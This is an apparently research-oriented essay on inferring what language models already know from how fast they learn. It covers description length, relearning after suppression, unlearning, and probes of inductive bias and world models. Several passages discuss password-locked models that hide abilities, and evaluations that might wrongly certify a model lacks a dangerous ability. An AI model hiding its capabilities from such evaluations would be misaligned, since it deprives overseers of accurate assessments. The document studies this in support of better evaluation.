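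Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, compared facts that a model knew with facts that it did not. They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google model, with ten different sets of worked examples. Each time they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 was right, and 36% of the facts were unknown.

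They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It did best on new questions after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports the same order in a newer experiment, in which the model got nearly all the known facts right within one or two passes and learned the unknown ones later.

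This is what the first view predicts, but two things weaken it as evidence. The model could already state many of the known facts when prompted, so those facts were not latent, and it is unsurprising that the model soon stated them after fine-tuning too. Unknown facts may also be slow to learn for some reason other than that the model lacks prior knowledge of them. According to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models make overconfident wrong predictions about individuals who are new to them, and need many training steps to correct these predictions. A model that spread its guesses evenly might learn the same facts from fewer bits.

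The closest match to the developer's problem is a study of facts that a model seldom gets right. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the codes for 800 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs of disease (ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251). Before fine-tuning, they sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having latent knowledge of the code if at least one was correct. The catalogue has 18,961 entries, so a model that picked codes from it at random would pass this test for about two of the 800 terms.

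At the start, the model's most probable answer was right for 22 terms. After 20 passes, it had learned 71.9% of the codes. It took an average of 2.9 passes to learn a code it had latent knowledge of and 11.4 to learn one it had no latent knowledge of. Codes that had come up in at least a tenth of the samples took 1.0 pass, compared with 3.4 for those that had come up less often.

Well-known terms might be easier to learn for other reasons, so Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how often each term and code appears in the medical literature and how many diseases the catalogue links to the term. After this adjustment, the model was still about 2.7 times as likely to learn a code in any given pass if it had latent knowledge of it. This figure is an average, because the advantage changed during training. The researchers also held out 379 terms from another catalogue, the Gene Ontology, that the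 model had initially got wrong. After training on other terms, the model got only 22 of these right, and it had latent knowledge of nearly all 22.

The codes all have the same form, so they probably differ less in difficulty than Gekhman and colleagues' questions do. The result is good evidence that latent knowledge speeds up learning. Fast learning is weaker evidence of latent knowledge, because that inference also depends on how common latent knowledge is. The model had latent knowledge of about a tenth of the held-out gene terms. Suppose a model has latent knowledge of 100 out of 1,000 facts, and within three passes it learns 60% of those and 10% of the other 900. It would learn 60 latent facts and 90 new ones, so most of the facts it learned quickly would be new to it, even though it was six times as likely to learn a given latent fact quickly as a given new one.

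### Two models and two tasks

One model may learn a subject faster than another model does simply because it is the better learner. Differences in a single model's learning speed across two subjects may also arise because one subject is easier, and the simple-task problem is an extreme case of this. Testing both models on both subjects addresses both objections.

Suppose the developer has an ordinary model, trained on unfiltered text, and a restricted model of the same size that has certainly never read about people. She also has a strong general learner, a much larger model that has never read about people either. She invents a task about imaginary creatures and the principles they follow, so no model can have read about them. She fine-tunes every model on each task by the same procedure and calculates the excess description length (EDL). Forty binary labels carry too few bits for this,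 so she uses 1,000 examples with four options each. All the models start at chance and reach the same low loss. The figures are invented.

| Model | EDL for predicting people | EDL for the invented task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 60 bits | 400 bits |
| Restricted model | 400 bits | 420 bits |
| Strong general learner | 80 bits | 90 bits |

The ordinary model needs far fewer bits for people than for the invented creatures. People might just be easier to predict, but the restricted model needs almost as many bits for one task as for the other, so this explains very little of the difference. The ordinary model might also be a better learner than the restricted one. On the invented task, though, it needs only 5% fewer bits. We can divide one advantage by the other:

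advantage from knowledge = (400 ÷ 60) ÷ (420 ÷ 400) ≈ 6.3

The ordinary model is about 6.7 times as efficient as the restricted one at learning about people, and nearly all of that advantage is specific to people. This supports the claim that the ordinary model already knew a good deal about them.

The strong general learner needs 80 bits for people, close to the ordinary model's 60, but it also needs only 90 for invented creatures that nobody had described before. It is 5 times as efficient as the restricted model on people and 4.7 times as efficient on the invented creatures. The ratio of these is 1.07, so almost all of its advantage comes from learning faster in general. Without the figure for invented creatures, we might take its 80 bits for people as a sign of knowledge.

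The developer can now test the scientific model itself. It learned about people quickly, so its figure for that task will be low whichever explanation is right. If it needs about 400 bits for the invented task, text about people probably slipped through the filter, but if it needs only about 90, it is probably just good at learning. Donoway and colleagues found that teaching a model a skill beforehand greatly reduced the information it needed for a related task. They could likewise add an unrelated task to their experiment.

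The saving from knowledge is better measured as a ratio than as a difference. Knowledge of people reduces what the ordinary model needs from 400 bits to 60, a saving of 340, but it can't save that much for a model that would need only 90 without it. If the ratio is the same for both models, a strong general learner that also knew about people would need about 90 × 60 ÷ 400, or 13.5 bits. That assumption may be wrong. Still, the better a model is at learning, the fewer bits knowledge can save, and the more easily a few improbable labels can hide the saving.

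### Finding a task of equal difficulty

The two tasks don't have to be equally difficult. If both models needed twice as many bits for the invented task (800 and 840 instead of 400 and 420), the advantage from knowledge would still be 6.3. The comparison goes wrong when a task is harder for one model than for the other for reasons unrelated to knowledge of people. For example, if the invented task mostly required memorising names while predicting people required general rules, a model with a good memory and little skill with rules would seem to know less about people than it did.

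Gekhman and colleagues considered using made-up facts as their unknown ones but worried that these might behave differently from real facts. They used real facts instead, so they could not be sure that the unknown ones were equally easy to learn.

An invented task can also be too similar to the real one. If the imaginary creatures save effort and avoid harm, the ordinary model can apply what it knows about people to them. It might then need 100 bits instead of 400, and look like a strong general learner. If the creatures do the opposite, its knowledge of people will slow its learning and make the gap between the tasks too large. Checking that every model starts at chance on the invented task would catch the worst cases but not all of them, because a model may need a few examples before its knowledge of people becomes useful.

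Disguising the real task, as Talmor and colleagues did with "ya" and "blah", keeps the underlying rule the same. But the disguise can make the rule harder to find, or a model that knows the subject well may still recognize it.

Separate facts allow a neater solution. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi point out that latent knowledge depends on both the model and the term, so one model may have latent knowledge of a term when another does not. A researcher could therefore choose some facts that only model A knows and others that only model B knows, and train both models on all of them. Each fact would be known to one model and new to the other, so its difficulty would affect the results for known and new facts equally. This design wouldn't work for an understanding of people unless someone could find a model that lacks it.

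### The cost of a second model

Filtering took less than 1% of the computation in O'Brien and colleagues' project, but pretraining another model on the filtered text is expensive. Few organisations could afford to do this for the largest models, and outsiders rarely have the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues released their models for others to study, but these are far smaller than the leading models and, as the researchers acknowledge, not competitive even with others of similar size.

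Lee and colleagues approximate a comparison model with less computation than retraining. They suppress the subject in an existing model, damage the weights, and then train the damaged model to imitate the suppressed one. In the small English–Korean and arithmetic models, the strongest setting produced a model that relearned the subject as slowly as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computation. With a model of 2 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues had enough computation for only a tiny share of the original amount of training, and the model lost nearly five points on a broad test of knowledge. A comparison model damaged in this way might learn slowly because of the damage rather than because it lacks knowledge of the subject.

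Another option is to train small pairs of models and extrapolate. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training text of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Larger models lost more from filtering, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. Results from a small pair would therefore probably understate the effect of filtering on a large one. They would also be little help in estimating how fast a large model learns a subject that is new to it, which is the figure the developer needs most.

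### Traces that a filter leaves

A model can learn about a subject from passing mentions in texts about other things. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training documents. Levine and colleagues filtered their old texts to remove anachronisms, but their model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

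Rathi and Radford's experiment suggests how much such traces can add up to. They filtered medical text out of the training data by removing either whole documents or individual tokens. Token filtering could remove a medical sentence from a document about something else and keep the rest. For the largest models, an unfiltered model matched the document-filtered model's loss on medical text with about 1/30 of the computation, and the token-filtered model's loss with less than 1/7,000. Most of that difference presumably comes from medical passages in documents that the document filter had let through.

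A comparison model that knows a little about the subject will learn it faster than one that knows nothing about it, so the researcher will underestimate what the model under test knew. A filter that removes too much will lead the researcher to overestimate it. A document can contain two terms from O'Brien and colleagues' list and still be ordinary biology, and a model that wasn't trained on such documents may learn the withheld subject slowly because it lacks the background.

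Both problems are worse for a subject like human behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, such as scientific facts. Knowledge of people is imprecise and spread across many documents, and the developer may never be sure that a model has none of it.

She could still vary the strictness of the filter, as Rathi and Radford did when they removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. She would train several versions of the scientific model, each on more strictly filtered text, and fine-tune them all on both tasks. If the bits needed for the task about people rise from 80 to 200 and then to 400, while the bits needed for the invented task stay the same, the looser filters let through something useful about people. If both figures rise together, the stricter filters have probably made the models worse at learning.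 If neither changes, the model may never have needed text about people to learn so quickly, or it may have learned about them from text that even the strictest filter leaves in.

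## Whether slow learning shows that knowledge is absent

If the versions of the scientific model trained on strictly filtered text needed 400 bits and the others needed 80, the developer would conclude from the slower learning that the stricter filters had removed knowledge. This is the inverse of inferring from fast learning that a model already has knowledge. Similarly, an evaluator who wants to certify that a model lacks a dangerous ability might fine-tune it on the task, see little progress, and report that it had no latent ability.

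Some evidence supports inferring from slow learning that knowledge is absent. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that latent knowledge was the strongest predictor of which codes their model acquired, so a code that the model learns slowly is less likely to be one it partly knew. As with fast learning, the strength of this inference depends on how common latent knowledge is. In the earlier invented case, 100 of 1,000 facts are latent, and three passes teach the model 60% of the latent facts and 10% of the others. The 850 facts it hasn't learned by then include 40 latent ones, so the chance that one of these slow facts is latent is 4.7%, down from 10%. If half of the 1,000 facts had been latent, 200 of the 650 slow ones would be latent, or 31%.

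Both figures assume that a model usually regains quickly what it already has, and some models don't.

### Rules that a model understands but no longer uses

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, studied models that stopped using some of their knowledge long before they lost it. They used an artificial grammar, which let them measure what a model wrote separately from what it understood.

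A sequence in this grammar starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds there are 16 visible tokens. The grammar has 24 symbols, and in the main experiment each symbol has six alternative pairs at every level. No pair stands for two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the starting symbol.

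Luo and colleagues pretrained networks with 12.6 million parameters on these sequences. They then deleted three of the six alternatives for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. This fine-tuning did not explicitly penalise the deleted rules.

At first, about half of the rules in the networks' output came from the deleted set. That share soon fell to nearly zero, first at the lowest level and last at the top. The time this took grew with the level ℓ roughly as 3^(ℓ/2), where 3 is the number of alternatives kept, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one.

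The networks could still parse the deleted rules for much longer. To test this, Luo and colleagues took a permitted sequence, replaced one pair with a deleted pair that stood for the same symbol, and compared the network's internal states for the two sequences. The states stayed nearly identical for orders of magnitude more steps than the network took to stop writing such pairs. During that time, when given a sequence full of deleted rules, the network could also predict a permitted ending about as well as possible.

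The two changes seem to have different causes. Each training step pushes the probability of the deleted rules down, so the weights keep moving in one direction. No such push acts on the network's understanding of those rules, which fades only because random differences between batches gradually shift the weights. If η is the learning rate and t the number of steps, then

movement from a steady push ∝ η × t

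movement from random differences ∝ η × √t

Raising the learning rate tenfold should therefore make the suppression 10 times faster and the loss of understanding 100 times faster. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates spanning a factor of ten, and the results fitted both predictions. When they also pulled the weights strongly enough towards their pretrained values, the networks stopped writing the deleted rules just as soon but kept their representations of those rules for the whole run.

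### How quickly the rules came back

Luo and colleagues then took copies of a network from different points in fine-tuning and trained them on the full grammar again. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules a copy used. Under the full grammar, the share would be 50%. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from random weights.

| Level of the rules | Copies taken after suppression, with understanding intact | Latest copy, with the representations lost |
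|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Slower than random weights | Slower |
| 2 and 3 | Faster | Slower |
| 4 (top) | Faster, by the largest factor | Faster |

The lowest-level rules are a counterexample to the inference that slow learning means knowledge is absent. The fine-tuned networks still represented these rules correctly, yet they took longer to start using them again than a network with random weights took to learn them from scratch. An untrained network learns these rules in very few steps because it only has to learn which pairs of tokens occur. The fine-tuned network first has to undo its suppression of the rules.

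An example with invented numbers shows why the levels differ. Suppose undoing the suppression takes 50 steps at any level, while learning from nothing takes 10 steps at the lowest level and 10,000 at the top. The network that already has the knowledge is then five times slower than one learning from nothing at the lowest level, and 200 times faster at the top. Slow relearning is therefore especially weak evidence that knowledge is absent when the task is simple or the comparison model learns very well.

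At every level, longer fine-tuning also made relearning slower. The slowdown began while the representations were still intact, because further training kept making the deleted rules less probable. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues found that their small password-locked models were harder to unlock when more data had been used to lock them. The time a model needs to recover an ability thus depends on how strongly earlier training suppressed it and how much of it is left.

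Measuring in bits has the same problem. A model that has learned to avoid the right answers needs many bits for each label at first, so its excess description length (EDL) could be higher than that of a model that never had the knowledge.

This is a problem for the view that knowledge is just ease of learning. By that standard, the fine-tuned network knows the lowest-level rules less well than an untrained one, even though the untrained network cannot read them at all. A supporter can answer that reading a rule and writing it are separate tasks, each with its own degree of ease. That seems right, but it means that slow progress at writing rules can't show how well the network reads them.

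The relearning result comes from a single random seed. A better comparison than random weights would be a network trained from the start on only the permitted rules. That network would also have learned to give the other rules very low probabilities, without ever having known them. If it learned them just as slowly, the delay would have nothing to do with hidden knowledge.

Luo and colleagues did make this kind of comparison in their natural-language experiment. They pretrained a model with 34 million parameters on passages that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100. They then took copies from different steps of the fine-tuning and retrained them on the mixed text, alongside a model previously trained only on English. The copy from step 100 recovered its French almost at once, but copies from step 1,000 onwards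 took nearly as long as the English-only model.

By then the model's internal states distinguished coherent French sentences from shuffled ones less well than before, so in this experiment slow relearning did go with a real loss of knowledge. However, Luo and colleagues used only one seed for this fine-tuning, and when they fine-tuned larger models on particular styles of code, they found the gap between the two kinds of forgetting only in some cases.

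### Other causes of slow learning

A model can also fail to show its knowledge because the training examples have the wrong form. For instance, Yoon and colleagues' model regained forgotten names more readily from questions worded like the test than from questions that contained the names. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tends to take fewer examples when its format matches that of the unlearning.

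Suppression often applies only to certain wordings. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models made many errors on the questions used to unlearn a claim, but far fewer on reworded versions of those questions. Unlearning also worked better on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice ones. An evaluator who trained and tested only on true-or-false questions could therefore mistake narrow suppression for missing knowledge.

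Learning may be slow because the learning rate is too low. In the grammar experiments, the networks took ten times as many steps to drop the deleted rules at the lowest learning rate as at the highest. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared two unlearning methods in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* One method seemed to do nothing at one learning rate but clearly beat the other at five times that rate. These experiments measured forgetting, but relearning probably depends on the learning rate in much the same way, because it adjusts the weights by the same kind of procedure.

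In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, poor demonstrations limited how far the locked models recovered, and good ones sometimes did too. When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, training on reference explanations left the model well short of its hidden performance, probably because it couldn't imitate them well. Training on demonstrations from the strong model it had originally learned to imitate brought it very close to that performance. Greenblatt and colleagues raise the same concern about a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic looked for dangerous abilities in its Claude 3 model by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the earlier model's answers were poor, a low score would be weak evidence of what the newer model could do.

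Long training can also make a model slower at learning anything new, an effect known as loss of plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle many times. After each cycle they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured the area under its loss curve, which is smaller for a faster learner. The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese from the second cycle on. A model with 83 million parameters began to get worse only after its seventh cycle, and the largest improved by more than 1.5% before it also began to get worse.

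These changes are small, partly because the area includes the loss that remains after a model has learned Vietnamese. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that the decline would begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with one billion parameters and after about 9 trillion tokens in a model with seven billion. This is a long extrapolation from 314 million parameters, but it agrees with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), which reports that extra pretraining on ordinary web text can lower a model's performance after fine-tuning. That decline appeared in billion-parameter models after more than 2 trillion tokens, but not consistently in larger models.

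A model that has lost plasticity should learn every new task slowly, so the developer could use her invented task about imaginary creatures to detect the problem. Developers can also deliberately train models to resist fine-tuning, in which case slow learning is weak evidence about what the model knows.

### Planted and pretrained knowledge

Researchers who study how fast hidden knowledge returns often teach the model some facts first, as Deeb and Roger did with invented birthdays, so that they know exactly what it knew. But according to *PULSE* (2025), an unlearning benchmark for models that handle both images and text, three widely used benchmarks test only facts added by fine-tuning, and facts from pretraining may be harder or easier to remove.

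Chew and colleagues directly compared the unlearning of planted and pretrained knowledge in two models that answer questions about images. They matched real faces with invented people and real landmarks with fictitious ones, planted the invented material by fine-tuning, and applied the same unlearning method to all of it. The models' performance on planted knowledge fell sharply within the first pass through the data, while performance on pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller in the average over eight methods, partly because some methods removed very little and others ruined the model. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that invented people were also easier to unlearn than celebrities in a text-only model with 7 billion parameters.

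One explanation is that planted knowledge can be undone by going back. The weights from before the planting lack the invented facts and have everything else, so a method that reverses the fine-tuning need not damage anything. No earlier version of the weights lacks only one real landmark. Chew and colleagues give a lower limit on what removing such knowledge does to the rest:

damage to other knowledge ≥ (μ ÷ 2) × (γ ÷ K)² − ε × (γ ÷ K)

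Here γ is how far the model's score on the unwanted knowledge must fall, and K is the most the score can change per unit of movement in the weights, so γ ÷ K is the minimum distance the weights must move. The constant ε limits how much other knowledge could improve at first, and μ sets how steeply that knowledge declines as the weights move further. The formula gives a positive number only if ε is small enough. It also assumes that every movement of the weights carries the penalty set by μ, which Chew and colleagues admit is a strong assumption. In effect, it assumes that pretrained facts are entangled with one another.

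Chew and colleagues measured the models' answers but didn't test whether the planted facts could be recovered, so those facts may have been quickly suppressed rather than erased. Deeb and Roger did test recovery, and two of their three unlearning methods seemed to erase the birthdays but not the facts from pretraining. A researcher who tested those two methods only on birthdays would have wrongly concluded that they also erase what the model learned in pretraining, which is most of what it knew.

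Planted locks can also lead to the opposite error. Greenblatt and colleagues' small models were harder to unlock if they had been trained with the lock from the start. A researcher who found that 50 examples were enough to unlock a model locked late in training might therefore give up too early on an ability that had been hidden throughout pretraining.

Pretrained knowledge isn't always durable. *How do language models learn facts?* reports that fine-tuning a model on new people made its performance on people from pretraining collapse within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Mixing in some of the old material softened the collapse, and fine-tuning only on people from pretraining caused no collapse. So how long a fact lasts depends on what the model trains on next, as well as on when it learned the fact.

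### What repeated failure supports

Suppose the developer fine-tunes the strictest version of the scientific model on descriptions of people, varying the format, the learning rate and the source of the demonstrations, and the model never gets more than 60% right. This result is an upper limit on how accessible the knowledge is to the methods she tried, with that much data. She can't easily conclude that the knowledge is absent, because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, there might be a prompt that works but is hard to find.

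The limit is still useful. Fine-tuning can change the weights directly, so it usually recovers at least as much as prompting does. Someone who can only write prompts would probably do no better than the developer did, though someone with better demonstrations might.

Repeated failures are weaker evidence against hidden knowledge if they could have a common cause. Suppose that a developer starts with even odds that the model has the knowledge, and that each kind of training would bring out existing knowledge 70% of the time. One failure lowers the probability to 23%, and three independent failures lower it to under 3%. But if one unsuitable format caused all three failures, the probability stays at 23%. The developer should therefore vary the things most likely to go wrong instead of repeating one procedure with new random seeds. She also needs to estimate the 70% figure, which she could do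 by running the same procedures on models known to have hidden knowledge from pretraining, such as Lee and colleagues' model that had once known Korean.

Training for longer is a poor way to find out whether a model already knows about particular people. With enough descriptions of them, the model would learn about them from the training, and long training can destroy the knowledge a researcher is looking for. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's model gave 43 correct Gene Ontology codes before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, it often lost the codes they had left out of the training set, while the risk of losing a code was 90% lower for those they had included.

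Luo and colleagues' bilingual experiment suggests a test that requires no learning. They measured how much better the model predicted a sentence after the sentences that actually preceded it than after sentences from other passages. Early in the English-only fine-tuning, when the model had already stopped writing French, a real French context still helped it as much as an English one. The developer could give the scientific model a laboratory log with an account of the technician's day, in which he slept badly and quarrelled with a colleague, and check whether the model predicts his skipped measurements better than it does with an account of a different day. If it does, the model can already use some knowledge about people, even if it learns slowly from the descriptions.

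## What the pattern of generalisation adds to learning speed

The laboratory log test examines what a model predicts without further training. A researcher can also examine what it predicts after training, in cases where the training examples are consistent with more than one answer.

Suppose that in each of the forty descriptions somebody looks for something, and the label gives the place where they look. A woman who wants her umbrella, for instance, goes to the hall cupboard, which is where she left it and also the last place the description mentions. If every example is like this, the labels fit at least two rules. One is that people look for a thing where they believe it is, and another is that they look in the last place the description mentions. The developer then tries a new case. A man leaves his wallet in a drawer and goes out, and while he is away his sister moves it to a cupboard.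 When he comes back, he will look in the drawer under the first rule and in the cupboard under the second. The forty labels support both rules equally, so the model's answer depends on what it was disposed to assume before it saw them.

Unlike the held-out fact test, this one works only if the training and test examples share at least one rule, preferably two. This makes it much better suited to testing a model's understanding of people.

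### Identical curves and opposite predictions

Two learners can have exactly the same learning curve and still disagree about the wallet. Suppose that each gives every rule it can state an initial weight, as in the example with 1,024 rules. Learner C gives the belief rule a weight of 16/128 and the last-mention rule 1/128. Learner D has these two weights the other way round, and the same weights as C on everything else. The two rules agree on every training example, so swapping their weights changes no prediction, and C and D have the same loss at every step. Once the labels have eliminated all the other rules, each learner has needed

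−log₂ (16/128 + 1/128) ≈ 2.9 bits

But no label has counted against either rule, so C still favours the belief rule by 16 to 1, and D still favours the other by 16 to 1. C therefore gives "drawer" a probability of 16/17, or 94%, and D gives it 6%.

The developer could not tell C from D by calculating anything from the two curves. C and D also have the same excess description length (EDL) if the test examples resemble the training ones. Learning speed depends on the total weight of all the rules that fit the examples, whereas generalisation depends on how the learner divides that weight among them.

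The same arithmetic measures the preference in bits. If the man does look in the drawer, C needs 0.09 bits to encode that label and D needs 4.1. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) recommends description length as a measure of inductive bias, a learner's preference among the rules that fit its data. One reason it gives is that researchers can compare two candidate rules directly, by labelling further examples according to each rule and seeing which set of labels the learner encodes in fewer bits.

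The design also addresses part of the second view. A good general learner can pick up a rule quickly from labels that support it, but that skill can't explain why the learner prefers one of two rules that the labels support equally. The preference must have another source, possibly pretraining.

### Grammatical rules and surface rules

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether pretraining changes such preferences in *Learning Which Features Matter*. Each of their 20 tasks paired one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, the correct label was 1 if the main verb had the "-ing" form. "Cats who eat mice are purring" meets this condition and "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not, so a model has to find the main verb, not just any "-ing". But in the training sentences, "the" also came before "a" whenever the label was 1, and only then. The test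 sentences reversed this pairing. They scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the grammatical labels, so a model that always followed the grammatical rule would get 1 and one that always followed the surface rule would get −1.

They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a language model first released in 2019, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which had trained on about 30 billion. As a control, they first gave every model each feature on its own, with unambiguous labels. Most models learned nearly all the features, but those with less than 100 million words of pretraining did badly on two of the grammatical ones.

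When both rules fitted the training data, however, the public model often favoured surface rules, and every other model clearly favoured them overall. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few of the 10,000 training sentences with ones that only the grammatical rule labelled correctly, and looked for the point at which the models began to favour that rule.

| Words of pretraining | Replacements needed, out of 10,000 sentences |
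|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
| 10 million | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | 10 or fewer |

A model can have a feature available without relying on it. The models learned most of the features from relatively little text, but they needed far more text before they used those features instead of shallower ones.

The models differed in more than the amount of text they were trained on. Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for the smaller datasets to avoid overfitting, and the public RoBERTa was also trained on news and web pages. These differences may explain some of the trend, but they are unlikely to explain why the public RoBERTa usually ignored the word "the" even when the word's presence predicted every label perfectly.

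### Predicting which feature a model will use

Lovering and colleagues (2021) used description length to predict such choices in advance, measuring how easily a probe can extract each feature from the pretrained model's internal states. If a probe needed 500 bits of labels to learn to detect "the" and 5,000 to learn to detect the form of the main verb, we would expect the fine-tuned model to rely on "the" unless its training examples discouraged this. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises the result as showing that a feature's influence on the model's decisions can be predicted from its extractability after pretraining and the evidence available during fine-tuning. It also reports a similar bias in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

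Learning speed and generalisation are thus less independent than C and D suggest. The relevant speed is how fast a probe learns one of two rival features relative to the other, and the learning curve for the ambiguous task doesn't show this.

The same kind of test works with examples in a prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well. The models strongly favoured sentiment over punctuation, for instance. Adding an instruction or using more meaningful labels could shift a preference, but strong preferences were hard to overcome.

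### The inductive bias probe

These experiments compare two rules that the researcher has picked. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) wanted to test for a whole way of organising a subject, which they call a world model. A world model consists of a set of possible states and a mapping from each input to its state. In the board game Othello, for instance, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. Different orders of play can often lead to the same board.

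Their inductive bias probe works like this:

1. Choose a world model, and give each state an arbitrary label, such as 0 or 1 at random.
2. Make a small training set of inputs with the labels of their states.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this set, and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy each time.
5. Check whether the copies treat inputs in the same state alike, and inputs in different states differently.

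The probe doesn't count correct answers, since a state that never came up in training could have either label. It uses two scores instead:

respecting state = how often two inputs in the same state get the same prediction

distinguishing state = 1 − how often two inputs in different states get the same prediction

A model that answered "1" to everything would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

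Several kinds of network pretrained on 20 million Othello games chose legal moves nearly all the time. With 100 training sets of 100 examples each, the pretrained transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer with no pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining had apparently given the transformer no tendency to generalise by the board.

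The copies seem to have grouped boards partly by which moves were legal. The pretrained transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. This makes sense because a network trained to predict moves doesn't need the rest of the board.

Pretraining had still taught the transformer something useful. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to judge whether black or white had more pieces, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. They report that models with better probe scores generally did better on such tasks, but this pair is an exception. A researcher who looked only at performance after fine-tuning would conclude that the pretrained transformer knew more about the board, which the probe scores don't support.

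### Planets without Newton

In the best-known use of the method, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted later positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, an orbit's future depends on its state, which consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer on small datasets whose labels were simple functions of this state, and compared them with an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the state directly. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

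They also asked for a particular quantity, the gravitational force between a planet and its star:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, and r is the distance between them. After training on the forces at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system, the transformer predicted the forces at the other points poorly. In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of new predictions. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program recovered the correct law all five times when it was given the oracle's predictions.

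In a smaller experiment, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given 450 positions from each of five orbits, with the force at ten of them, and asked to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't explain what the numbers measured. Most of the predictions were poor, though all three models had surely read Newton's law many times. So a model may know a law and still fail to use it to extend a set of examples, perhaps because it hasn't recognised that the law applies.

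### Did the fine-tuning destroy the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbital experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and concluded that the model had encoded the physics until fine-tuning erased it. They left the pretrained weights unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from the model's internal states. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's predictions correlated with the true force at 0.91. The correlation was 0.45 for a linear probe of the raw positions and only 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned model. After fine-tuning, the deeper layers encoded speed and distance less well, but encoded mass as well as before.

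Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This is a good objection to the test on our own solar system, but it doesn't explain the larger test, where the simulated stars varied up to tenfold in mass and the program still found nonsensical formulas.

The two groups are also measuring different things. Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe may find many quantities in a model's states without showing which of them the model uses. Related experiments in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) give this some support, since better readouts of physical quantities didn't automatically make long forecasts more reliable. Most plausibly, the pretrained model held much of the information needed to calculate force but didn't tend to build on it when it learned something new.

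Fine-tuning can also fail to spread new information through a model that has a good internal map. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a model on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities. The model never saw the cities' coordinates, but its internal states formed a recognisable map of the world. Park then fine-tuned it on questions about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using one kind of question at a time. Fine-tuning on angles between cities let the model use the new cities in the other six kinds of question too, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use them only for distances. The model started with the same map both times, so its failure to generalise from distances can't show that the map was missing.

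### Architecture, simplicity or knowledge

A preference for one rule may come from the network's design rather than from anything it has stored. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The original planetary model put each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues gave their networks continuous coordinates instead, and added noise in training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use.

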